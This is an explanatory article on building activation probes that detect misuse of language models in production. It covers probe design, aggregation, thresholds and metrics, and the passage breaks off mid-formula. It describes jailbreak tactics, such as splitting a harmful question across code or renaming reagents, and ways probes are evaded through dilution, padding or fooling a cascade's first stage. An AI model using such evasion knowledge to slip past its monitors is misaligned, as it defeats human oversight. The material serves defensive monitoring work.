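# Choosing a probe design for detecting misuse of language models in production: linear, nonlinear and ensembled probes

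## What an activation probe is and why developers use one against misuse

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing a text and turns them into a score for some property of the text. Companies that run large models use probes to detect misuse, such as a request for help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The probe leaves the model unchanged, and other software acts on the score.

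Companies want such a monitor because they cannot rely on the model to refuse. They train models to turn down harmful requests, but people write jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around this training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried thousands of jailbreaks about chemical weapons on an Anthropic model protected only by refusal training, and 86% succeeded. They had kept only jailbreaks that work on a model without such training, so the figure describes competent attacks rather than everyday ones.

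### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of usually thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. For each token, a layer computes an update from that token's vector and the vectors at earlier tokens, then adds the update to the token's vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

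This gives a probe many values to work with. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model with 46 layers and a vector of 4,096 numbers at each layer, or about 188,000 values per token. Ordinarily, the model uses these values to produce its answer and the system then discards them.

To continue a text well, a model has to compute what the text is about, so we can expect its activations to contain traces of misuse. Because the updates carry information forward from earlier tokens, an activation near the end of a prompt can reflect the whole request. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* likens these internal states to gut intuitions. A probe can work with much less, as long as harmful and harmless texts produce activations that differ in some consistent way, which has to be tested by experiment. The technique dates from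 2016, when Alain and Bengio, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks. They compared these probes to thermometers because they take a reading without influencing the network.

### From an activation to an action

A linear probe, the simplest kind, stores one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds everything up:

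z = w · x + b

Here x is the activation, w the list of weights and b the constant. The result z is the logit, the probe's raw score. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns the logit into a number between 0 and 1. For example, an invented activation of (0.5, −1.0, 2.0) with weights (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) gives products of 0.5, −0.5 and 1.6. Adding these to a constant of −0.6 gives a logit of 1.0, which the sigmoid turns into 0.73. A real probe does the same sum with thousands of terms.

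To train the probe, a developer collects texts labeled harmful or harmless, runs the model on them, and saves the activations. The developer then adjusts w and b until the probe's scores match the labels as closely as possible. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, this means fitting 4,097 values, compared with the billions in the model.

Developers often train a probe on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, while nearly all real traffic is harmless, so a score of 0.73 does not mean that the user is 73% likely to be an attacker. The developer has to pick a threshold, a score above which the system acts, and this choice matters as much as the probe. A low threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent people. Sharma and colleagues set up an early prototype to stop as many attacks as possible, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.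 That prototype used separate language models rather than probes. The trade-off is harder for some subjects. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose to study cyberattacks partly because malicious prompts look so much like the ones that security staff write to defend their own systems.

When a probe's score exceeds the threshold, the bluntest action is to block the exchange. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a softer approach for Sol and Terra, two of the three models in that family. When the activation classifiers, OpenAI's name for its probes, point to harmful content, the system pauses the text before it reaches the user while a separate check decides whether to block it. Anthropic likewise escalates suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Escalation lets a developer set a lower threshold, since a false alarm at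 the first step leads to some extra computing and perhaps a short delay instead of a refusal. OpenAI built on the GPT-5.6 safeguards for its next flagship model, and in *Path to Astra* (2026) it told users that the extra safety checks can still slow, pause or stop legitimate work.

A developer can also just log the scores. This is a sensible first step because it shows how often the probe would flag real users before it can interrupt any of them.

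### Scoring the prompt or the answer

Scoring the prompt is easier than scoring the response, because the whole text is available before the model starts writing and needs only one decision. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues classified only prompts, both because the guarded model processes that text anyway, so a classifier can share its computation, and because prompts make up the vast majority of all tokens. In 1,000 exchanges that Sharma and colleagues drew at random from Claude.ai, inputs averaged about 19,323 tokens and outputs 607, a ratio of 32 to 1. Kramár and colleagues also monitor only the input.

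But attackers can hide the purpose of a prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe attackers who scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to piece it together. An answer can also look harmless to anyone who has not seen the prompt, for example if the model was told to call chemical reagents "food flavorings". A probe that reads the answer's tokens has an advantage here, because the activation at each new token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far.

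Streaming classification means scoring an answer while the model is still writing it. Chat users expect to see words as they appear, so the classifier has to give a score at every token, before the answer is complete, although its training labels usually describe the whole exchange. Two answers may open with the same harmless paragraph and only one go on to something dangerous, and no classifier could tell them apart at the end of that paragraph. Mistakes are also hard to undo. The system cannot take back text that the user has read, and one false alarm anywhere in a long answer cuts off the rest.

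Sharma and colleagues checked how often harmful text gets out before their output classifier flags an answer. They took 10,000 answers to jailbreaks, cut off each answer the classifier caught at the token where its score first crossed the threshold, and had a language model assess the remaining text. The fragment was already harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts. That rate is reassuring, but it depends on the surrounding software stopping the output at the flag. During an invitation-only bug-bounty program that paid participants for breaking the prototype, a programming error let them receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag, and one report at first looked like a jailbreak that worked on every question.

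Probes are also quick. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that a probe can score an answer while the guarded model generates it, whereas a separate classifier adds a delay of at least one full pass through its own layers. The difference mostly disappears for prompts, since a small separate classifier can run in parallel.

### The cost of an external classifier

An external classifier is a separate language model that reads the text and judges whether it is misuse. It runs every token through its own layers, repeating much of the work the guarded model has just done. Kramár and colleagues point out that this could double the cost if the classifier is about as capable as the guarded model. A smaller classifier costs less to run but is weaker. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data and found that larger ones resisted jailbreaks better.

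For its 2025 system, Anthropic trained two classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One scored prompts and the other scored answers as they streamed. A language model wrote the training examples from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content is harmful and which is not. Anthropic reports that the classifiers cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the computing needed to run the model for users (inference) by 23.7%, and raised refusals on production traffic, meaning the conversations of real users, by 0.38 percentage points.

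Both numbers are less precise than they look. Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7% from average token counts and Anthropic's list prices, assuming that the system stores the classifiers' fixed instructions instead of recomputing them. The refusal figure is based on about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

Later work reduced refusals without using a probe, but it did not solve the problem of added compute. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that a later version of the same two-classifier design refused only 0.073% of production traffic. When they switched to a single classifier that reads the answer together with its prompt, which resisted attacks better, the safeguards needed a further 50% more compute.

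A probe uses activations the model has already computed, so the only extra work is the probe's own arithmetic. For a linear probe, this takes several orders of magnitude fewer operations per token than even a small external classifier. Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1% for its later system, in which a probe screens everything and an external classifier runs only on what the probe flags.

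In exchange for this saving, developers lose some flexibility. A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so a developer who replaces the model has to train a new probe. An external classifier needs only text, so the developer can keep using it with the new model.

It is less clear how well probes resist a determined attacker. Anthropic argues that they are harder to fool because a model's internal representations are much more difficult to manipulate than its output. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues were more cautious. Nobody had attacked their probes directly, and they thought probes might do relatively worse under such attacks, partly because a probe is built into the model under attack. People have since spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break Anthropic's newer system, and it held up well, but it combines a probe with an external classifier, so the test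 is weak evidence about the probe alone. Results from Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind give some support to the more cautious view. Their probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones until they changed the design, and their improvements did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### The choices in building a probe

A developer who decides to read activations still has most of the design to settle.

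- **Layers.** A probe can read a single layer or join the activations of several into one longer vector, at the price of more weights to fit.
- **Nonlinearity.** An MLP probe passes each activation through a small neural network before scoring it, and so can respond to combinations of values that a weighted sum misses.
- **Aggregation.** Some rule, such as a mean or a maximum, has to turn the scores of many tokens into one score for the text, and it largely determines whether a few harmful sentences in a long document still count.
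- **Classifier heads.** For more computing than a probe needs, a developer can retrain a copy of the model's last layer or layers as a classifier that reuses everything computed below it.
- **Ensembles.** Combining a probe's score with another classifier's helps to the extent that the two make different mistakes.
- **Cascades.** A cheap classifier can screen all traffic and pass only some cases to a costlier one, which saves money but gives an attacker who fools the first stage a way past the second.

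## Measuring what a probe catches and what it costs

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses. Researchers often report recall, which is the share of harmful cases the classifier catches. A false negative rate of 10% is the same as a recall of 90%. Changing the classifier's threshold affects both error rates, so either one is hard to interpret without the other.

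### Why rare misuse calls for a very low false positive rate

Suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, and that a classifier has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 9 of the harmful exchanges and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Statisticians call the share of correct flags precision. If p is the share of exchanges that are harmful, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

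precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Because p is so small, precision depends mostly on F. Raising recall to 100% adds one true flag and moves precision from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting F to 0.01% instead moves it to about 8%. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could raise only one false alarm in about 111,000 harmless exchanges. A system that responds to a flag with a second check can tolerate a higher F than one that refuses outright.

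Very low false alarm rates are also hard to measure. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its model Beam, and reports tests of it and several other classifiers on 3,217 harmless coding sessions. One external classifier flagged none of them, but with a sample of that size, its true rate could still be as high as 0.12%. To show that a rate is below 0.01%, a developer needs roughly 30,000 harmless cases without a single false alarm.

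A false positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing which harmless texts were used, so the choice of harmless cases matters as much as their number. Alfano and colleagues set the threshold of their probe, the Iris Cyber Probe (ICP), so that it flagged at most 5% of a validation set of harmless sessions, many of them about security. At that threshold, the probe flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions in the main test set, 0.56% of the ordinary coding sessions, and 19% of a small sample of harmless sessions supplied by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to test them.

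Live traffic isn't labeled as harmful or harmless, so developers measure the flag rate, the share of all traffic that the classifier flags. When misuse is rare, this is close to the false positive rate. Developers can measure it in a shadow deployment, where they log the classifier's scores without acting on them.

### Areas under a curve

Recall and the false positive rate both depend on the threshold. To compare classifiers across thresholds, researchers plot recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

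The plain AUROC is a poor guide to deployment because 90% of the ROC curve's horizontal axis lies above a false positive rate of 10%, where no company would run a misuse classifier. For example, Alfano and colleagues scored 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests with their probe and three external classifiers. The probe had the highest AUROC, at 0.962, but all three external classifiers did better at false positive rates below 10%.

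In Anthropic's 2025 study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used log-space AUROC, the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate. They plotted the false positive rate on a logarithmic axis from 0.1% to 10%, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. If the axis is scaled to width 1, the area is an average of recall over the whole range. They preferred this average to recall at a single false positive rate, which they found too noisy.

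Alfano and colleagues kept the ordinary axis and cut it off at 10%. They computed the area A under the curve up to that point and rescaled it so that guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. With α = 0.1, the formula is

pAUROC = ½ × (1 + (A − α²/2) / (α − α²/2))

The term α²/2 is the area under the curve for random guessing. ICP's score of 0.884 corresponds to an average recall of about 78% over the range. False positive rates from 1% to 10% make up nine tenths of that range, so the measure favors classifiers that do well at fairly high false positive rates.

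The same classifier can score very differently on the two scales. Suppose it catches 40% of harmful cases at any false positive rate up to 1%, and 80% at rates from 1% to 10%. It would score 0.60 on Anthropic's scale and 0.87 on Reflection AI's. Random guessing would score about 0.02 on the first scale and 0.5 on the second.

### Errors at a fixed threshold

A deployed system runs at one threshold, and two of the studies measure errors at a single threshold. In Anthropic's 2026 study, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of logged ChatGPT conversations. They ran the classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and reported the attack success rate. An attack counts as successful if a language model, grading with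 a checklist, judges the answer harmful and the classifier never flags it.

This fixes the false positive rate at a level that a company might accept, so differences in attack success are easy to interpret. But WildChat is only a stand-in for a company's own traffic. Two earlier Anthropic systems with thresholds set this way refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic, so the same 0.1% on WildChat could lead to quite different refusal rates for real users. The measure also counts a flag as a successful detection even if it comes after the harmful part of the answer, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues acknowledge may understate attack success.

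An attack success rate is usually much lower than a false negative rate, because many attacks fail even without a classifier. An automated attacker built by Gray Swan made 15,507 attacks on Beam, and 1,282 (8.27%) succeeded. When Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attacks, ICP flagged all but 87. Those 87 give an attack success rate of 0.56% across all attacks, but a false negative rate of 6.8% across the successful ones. The attacker did not adapt to the probe in this test, because it never saw the probe's decisions.

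For human attackers who can adapt, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues count high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Dividing by the number of queries roughly adjusts for differences in how much effort people spent on each system. The systems in the study had only between one and thirteen such vulnerabilities, so a handful can decide the result.

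Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, combine nine error rates into one number. Four are false positive rates and five are false negative rates, each from a different test set, such as long prompts or jailbreaks. The weighted error is

E = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where eᵢ is the error rate on test set i and wᵢ its weight. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on "hard negatives" 2. Hard negatives are harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a famous breach happened. The weights express a policy: almost never bother ordinary users, and accept some mistakes with people who ask about hacking. Kramár and colleagues choose each probe's threshold by minimizing E on validation data and then report E on the test sets.

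Their reported errors do not match these weights. Recomputing E from the nine error rates in the paper reproduces the published totals only if missed attacks have a weight of 2 instead of 5. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to act as an external classifier, weights of 50, 2 and 2 give the published 2.04%, while the stated weights give 3.14%. With the stated weights, Gemini 2.5 Pro also drops from second place to fourth, behind two probes.

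Even with consistent weights, the separate error rates are more informative than the weighted error, which can be small when a probe misses many attacks. An earlier version of the metric gave missed attacks a weight of 1. With thresholds chosen for that version, a linear probe that averages over all tokens missed every long-context attack and 89% of the jailbreaks, but its weighted error was only 1.63%. Small differences in weighted error are also unreliable, because one more false alarm among the 812 harmless long prompts would raise a published error by about 0.05 percentage points, which is more than the gap between some of the leading probes.

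### The four studies side by side

| Study | Model probed | Harm domain | Text scored | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (Anthropic, 2025) | Largest model in a Claude 3 Sonnet family | Biological weapons | Prompts | Area under the ROC curve on a logarithmic axis, false positive rates 0.1% to 10% |
| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (Anthropic, 2026) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Prompts together with answers, during generation | Attack success rate at 0.1% refusals on WildChat |
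| Kramár and colleagues (Google DeepMind, 2026) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cyberattacks | Prompts, including multi-turn conversations and prompts of up to about a million tokens | Weighted error over nine test sets |
| Alfano and colleagues (Reflection AI, 2026) | Beam, 501 billion parameters | Cyberattacks | Requests and the model's reasoning, answers and tool calls in agent sessions | Partial area under the ROC curve, false positive rates up to 10% |

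These results can't be converted to one scale, because the studies used different test texts as well as different formulas. The harmless texts range from everyday chats to prompts chosen because they look dangerous. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues included many of these dangerous-looking prompts, from a benchmark called OR-Bench, and expected their false positive rates to be far higher than in normal use. The harmful texts also differ, and cyberattacks are especially hard to tell from legitimate work.

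The studies also count different things. Alfano and colleagues had a language model divide every session into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, and label each chunk separately. At the 5% setting, ICP caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks. It flagged 10.8% of the harmless chunks but only 5.4% of the harmless sessions. The chunk rate is higher because nearly all the false alarms fell inside harmful sessions, where the probe flagged 21% of the harmless chunks, compared with 0.8% in harmless sessions. The researchers read some of these false alarms, and many seemed to contain harmful content that the labeling model had missed, so part of the measured error probably comes from the labels.

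Changing the threshold alone can greatly change a probe's recall. At the stricter threshold, which allowed flags on only 1% of harmless validation sessions, ICP's recall on harmful chunks fell from 93.1% to 65.0%. Neither figure is comparable with an Anthropic result at a 0.1% false positive rate. Comparisons are more useful when the designs were tested in the same study, on the same texts, and at the same false positive rate.

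The external classifiers that probes are compared against also vary. Anthropic trained its own for the task, whereas Google DeepMind and Reflection AI prompted general-purpose models. The claim that a probe is as good as an external classifier is therefore stronger in Anthropic's case.

### Counting a probe's operations

A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation value it reads. If it reads every layer of a model with L layers and d activation values per layer, it needs about 2 × L × d operations per token.

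Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate this for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B as about 377,000 operations, using L = 46 and d = 4,096. Those dimensions are probably too small. Gemma 3 27B appears to have 62 layers and a width of 5,376, which would give about 667,000. For an external classifier, the usual estimate is two operations per parameter per token, or about 8 billion for a model with 4 billion parameters. That is roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe needs with the first set of dimensions and 12,000 times as many with the second, so the probe needs far less computation either way. A probe on a single layer of width 4,096 needs only about 8,000 operations.

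Nonlinear probes can stay in the same range because they don't have to read every layer. Alfano and colleagues estimate that ICP, which reads one layer and keeps a memory of earlier tokens, takes about 688,000 operations per token. Their test sessions average about 41,000 tokens, and monitoring a session of that length with ICP takes fewer operations than processing one token with Kimi K3, the largest of their external classifiers.

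Cunningham, Peng and colleagues plotted their probes at 0.1% of the guarded model's compute, but they made that number up for illustration because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture secret. A linear probe probably uses much less. The compute for an external classifier is harder to estimate because it depends on how often the classifier runs. A classifier that judges every step of a long session has to process the earlier steps again each time, unless the system saves and reuses its previous work. Alfano and colleagues assumed that the system could do this for 85% of the classifier's input.

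### What serving a probe costs

Operation counts leave out the time needed to move data and coordinate the machines, which in practice can matter far more than the arithmetic. A serving engine, the software that runs a model for many users at once, packs tokens from different conversations into one batch, and the makeup of the batch changes at every step. A probe has to find the right activations in that batch and match each one to its conversation. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents an open-source library for this job, notes that common research tools for reading activations do not keep track of user requests or time limits. Without such a library, a team has to modify the serving engine itself and decide what happens when the probe falls behind or crashes.

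Alfano and colleagues measured the overhead by adding ICP to SGLang, a widely used serving engine. They ran Beam on four NVIDIA B300 GPUs with 1 to 64 simultaneous users, in two 20-minute runs per setup. The system held back each generated token until the probe had scored it. They tested the probe first on one of the four GPUs running Beam, then on a separate fifth GPU.

| At 64 users | No probe | Probe on a shared GPU | Probe on a fifth GPU |
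|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of output throughput | – | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Median time for a complete response | 3.16 s | 3.72 s | 3.50 s |

On the shared GPU, the median wait for the first token also rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Beam uses about 23 billion of its parameters for each token, which takes about 46 billion operations. The probe's arithmetic adds only about 0.0015% to that, but the measured loss of throughput is thousands of times larger.

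Alfano and colleagues cite the 0.6% throughput loss in the last column in their abstract, but it understates the overhead because it doesn't account for the fifth GPU, which only scores tokens. Throughput per GPU falls by about 20%, unless one scoring GPU can serve several copies of the model. Responses also take 11% longer than without a probe. However, the measured throughput losses are small enough to be partly noise. Repeated runs without any probe differed by up to 1.4%, and about 0.8 percentage points of the 4.8% loss came from a slightly longer measurement period.

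These results apply to a probe that reads one layer with 5,120 numbers per token. The all-layer probe in Anthropic's example does fewer operations than ICP but reads about 188,000 numbers per token, 37 times as many as the single-layer probe. If the system has to copy them to another GPU, the copying could well add more overhead than the scoring. None of the four studies reports a serving benchmark for a probe of this kind, so its real overhead is less certain than its operation count suggests.

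Some of the added delay comes from holding back tokens, and a developer could avoid that part by accepting that some harmful text will reach the user before the probe flags it.

### Memory and data transfer during training

Training a probe takes little arithmetic, but it needs the activations of every token in the training texts, which take up much more storage than the texts themselves. At two bytes per number, the activations from one layer of width 5,120 take about 10 kilobytes per token. ICP's training set has 2.1 billion tokens, so storing their activations from one such layer would take about 22 terabytes. Storing activations from every layer of Anthropic's 46-layer example would take nearly 800 terabytes for the same number of tokens.

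A developer can save the activations once and load them for each training run, or run the language model again whenever the probe needs them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues recommend running the model again. They found that moving activations from the accelerator's fast memory to ordinary memory or remote storage took far longer than recomputing them. They also trained several probe variants at once on each fresh batch, so that the variants shared a single run of the model.

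Kramár and colleagues give the opposite advice and store activations on disk. They think the advice differs because their probes read one layer, while Anthropic's read all of them. Their main training set was also small, with 3,175 mostly short examples, so they could load everything into memory at once. Saving activations let them try new designs quickly and train on much smaller machines than the ones that run Gemini.

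Collecting activations in bulk is feasible even for very large models. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open-weight model. At one layer, that is more than ICP's whole training set.

When Kramár and colleagues added prompts of up to a million tokens to the training data, training cost 22 times as much as it did on short texts. The activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory, even on a large cluster, so they had to write their own software to swap data in and out during training. The cost was a major reason they looked for probe designs that could learn from short texts and still work on long ones.

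## Training a linear probe on one layer

To build a linear probe on one layer, a developer collects labeled exchanges, normalizes the activations, fits the weights, chooses an aggregation rule and sets a threshold. Fitting the weights is routine, but getting good labels and combining many token scores into one decision are harder.

### Collecting labeled exchanges

Real misuse is rare, so developers train probes largely on text that language models write for the purpose. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. Their pipeline rewrote prompts in cipher, in other languages or inside jailbreak templates, so the probe also learned from disguised requests.

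Synthetic text can contain words that give away its label. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognize conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, it used a few such words too often. They got better data by having it invent varied situations first and then write messages for each. They also removed examples that a word-counting classifier could label from such words alone. Even so, their probe rated a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but as low-stakes once they deleted "emergency".

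The developer splits the examples into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set. Near-copies of a prompt have to go in the same set, because a probe trained on a prompt will score misleadingly well on a translation of it. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a small harmfulness probe built from 900 harmful and 900 harmless prompts. Near duplicates were grouped before the split, and all altered versions of a prompt were kept on the same side.

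A probe can be trained on graded scores instead of yes-or-no labels. In Anthropic's 2026 study, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained their probe on scores from an external classifier they had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. This worked about as well as training on the yes-or-no labels from their synthetic data.

### Normalizing activations and fitting the weights

Some of the numbers in an activation vary far more than others. The usual remedy is to subtract each number's average over the training set and divide by its standard deviation:

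x̃ⱼ = (xⱼ − μⱼ) / sⱼ

This adds no work in production, because the developer can fold the averages and standard deviations into the weights and the constant after training.

Logistic regression then looks for weights that make the probe's probabilities match the labels. For a text with logit z and label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the loss is

ℓ(z, y) = −y log σ(z) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(z))

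This is called binary cross-entropy. A logit of 2 costs 0.13 if the text is harmful and 2.13 if it is harmless, so confident mistakes are expensive. Over N training texts, the developer minimizes

J(w, b) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(w · x̃ᵢ + b, yᵢ) + (λ/2) Σⱼ wⱼ²

The last term penalizes large weights. If there are fewer texts than numbers in the activation, some set of weights can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Without a penalty, training would find such weights and keep enlarging them. The penalty also makes normalization important. A number that varies by only 0.01 needs a weight 100 times as large as one that varies by 1 to have the same effect, and the penalty would shrink that weight.

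The developer tries several values of λ and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Software often takes C instead, and a smaller C means a stronger penalty. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, λ = 1/(CN). Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, probed a version of GPT-4o at OpenAI and found that C = 0.001 worked best for raw activations. This is a thousandth of the library's default of 1, so the default is a poor guide. For a given λ, the problem has a single best solution, so in principle the result doesn't depend on the random starting point.

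### Combining the scores of many tokens

The formula above assumes one vector per text, but a text has an activation for every token. The simplest solution is to average them. For a linear probe, averaging the activations and averaging the logits give the same answer:

w · ((1/T) Σₜ hₜ) + b = (1/T) Σₜ (w · hₜ + b)

where hₜ is the activation at token t and T the number of tokens. A developer can therefore train on a single averaged vector per text. For 70,000 prompts and a width of 4,096, that takes about 0.6 gigabytes at two bytes per number, however long the prompts are.

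The weakness of the mean is dilution. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, of which 10 are harmful with a logit of +4 and 990 are harmless with a logit of −2. The mean is

(10 × 4 + 990 × (−2)) / 1,000 = −1.94

A harmless text would score −2.00, so the harmful passage raises the score by only 0.06. With these logits, harmful tokens would have to make up a third of the text for the mean to reach zero. If the probe instead averages over each run of 10 tokens and keeps the highest average, the same text scores +4.

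Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared a mean probe with two alternatives. The moving-average probe trains in exactly the same way as the mean probe, but in use it turns each token's score into a probability sₜ and keeps a running average:

EMAₜ = α sₜ + (1 − α) EMAₜ₋₁

The exponential moving average (EMA) starts at 0 with α = 0.5, and the final score is the highest value it reaches. Each token counts half as much as the one after it, so the last four tokens have 94% of the weight. In the example, the harmful passage would bring the average to about 0.98. But a single stray token at +4 would still bring it to 0.55, so the rule gives only modest protection against isolated errors.

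The appended-question probe adds a question after the prompt, asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and reads the activation at the final token. That activation should contain the relevant evidence, because the model needs it to answer the question. Processing the extra tokens can delay the start of the model's response to the user. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put this processing at about 3% of the model's compute. During streaming, a developer would have to append the question again at every check.

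They compared these probes with external classifiers of several sizes, trained on the same data. The moving-average and appended-question probes performed about equally well, between the classifiers that use 2% and 9% as much compute as the guarded model. The mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which uses 0.6%. The mean and moving-average probes differ only in how they combine scores, so that difference accounts for the whole gap between them. The comparison with external classifiers is less certain, because longer training might have improved the small ones.

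Tillman and Mossing also found that appending a question helps, especially when there are few training examples. They trained probes on English text and tested them on other languages, or trained them on one type of message and tested them on another format. Probes with an appended question did at least as well as ordinary ones in these tests. Their version uses more compute than Anthropic's because it reformats the whole conversation and runs the model on it again.

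The mean sometimes works well. McKenzie and colleagues found it nearly as good as the best of six aggregation rules, while reading only the last token did consistently badly. They were looking for high-stakes conversations, where the evidence is often spread across the whole text, and their texts were much shorter than the prompts that cause trouble for misuse probes. When a large codebase contains a harmful request, the evidence is in a small part of a long prompt.

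### Setting the threshold

To set the threshold, the developer scores harmless validation texts and picks the value that gives the desired false positive rate. With 10,000 texts and a target of 0.1%, the threshold is the 11th-highest score, which leaves 10 texts above it. With only 1,000 texts, a single odd example would largely determine the threshold.

The developer has to set the threshold using the final aggregation rule, because taking the maximum gives higher scores than taking the mean. The validation texts also need to resemble the traffic the probe will monitor. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set their probe and their external classifiers to flag 0.1% of general chats, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

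Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the mean and moving-average rules under much harder conditions. Their long prompts were mostly code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the harmful ones contained a short request for help with a cyberattack. The table gives error rates for both linear probes, each at one threshold.

| Test set | Mean probe | Moving-average probe |
|---|---|---|
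| **Harmless texts flagged** | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 1.01% |
| Short security questions | 11.41% | 16.78% |
| Security conversations | 8.20% | 75.41% |
| Long prompts | 0.5% | 13.55% |
| **Attacks missed** | | |
| Short prompts | 13.69% | 11.37% |
| Conversations | 63.32% | 5.41% |
| Long prompts | 99.13% | 1.73% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.95% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.56% | 14.15% |

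The mean probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt, as expected from the dilution example. Dilution probably also explains part of its poor performance on jailbreaks, since many of them wrap the request in other text. The moving-average probe caught nearly all the long attacks but flagged 110 of the 812 harmless long prompts, compared with 4 for the mean probe.

Taking the maximum score across tokens makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because every extra token is another chance for one. If harmless tokens independently scored above the threshold about once in 6 million tokens, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 14% chance of being flagged, compared with under 0.02% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. A developer could raise the threshold for longer prompts, but attackers could then hide a harmful request by padding it with extra text.

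Part of the failure comes from the threshold, which Kramár and colleagues set using validation data that contained only short attacks and ordinary short prompts. That data included no security conversations, so it is less surprising that the moving-average probe flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations. (There were apparently only 61 of these, judging from the published percentages.) A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed more attacks. Neither linear probe looks deployable at these settings, and the results led Kramár and colleagues to aggregation rules that learn which tokens to count.

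### When one label covers a whole exchange

A streaming probe has to score every token, so the simplest approach is to train it on every token with the label of the whole exchange. But if two answers share a harmless opening and only one turns dangerous, the same opening is labeled harmful in one and harmless in the other. The loss then pushes the probe toward a 0.5 probability of harm throughout the opening.

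Cunningham, Wei and colleagues deal with this by changing the training in two ways. They first smooth the logits with a sliding mean over the last M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (1/M) Σₖ zₜ₋ₖ, for k = 0 to M − 1

They use M = 16. A lone token at +10 among tokens at −2 then gives a smoothed logit of −1.25, so an isolated spike doesn't trigger a flag. Smoothing also dilutes short passages somewhat, so the 10-token passage at +4 from the earlier example now peaks at +1.75. When they varied the window, attack success was lowest at around 16 tokens and rose for much shorter or longer windows. In use, they replace the sliding mean with an exponential moving average, which stores one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores.

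They also weight the loss at each token by how harmful the probe currently judges the text to be:

L = Σₜ wₜ ℓ(z̄ₜ, y), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

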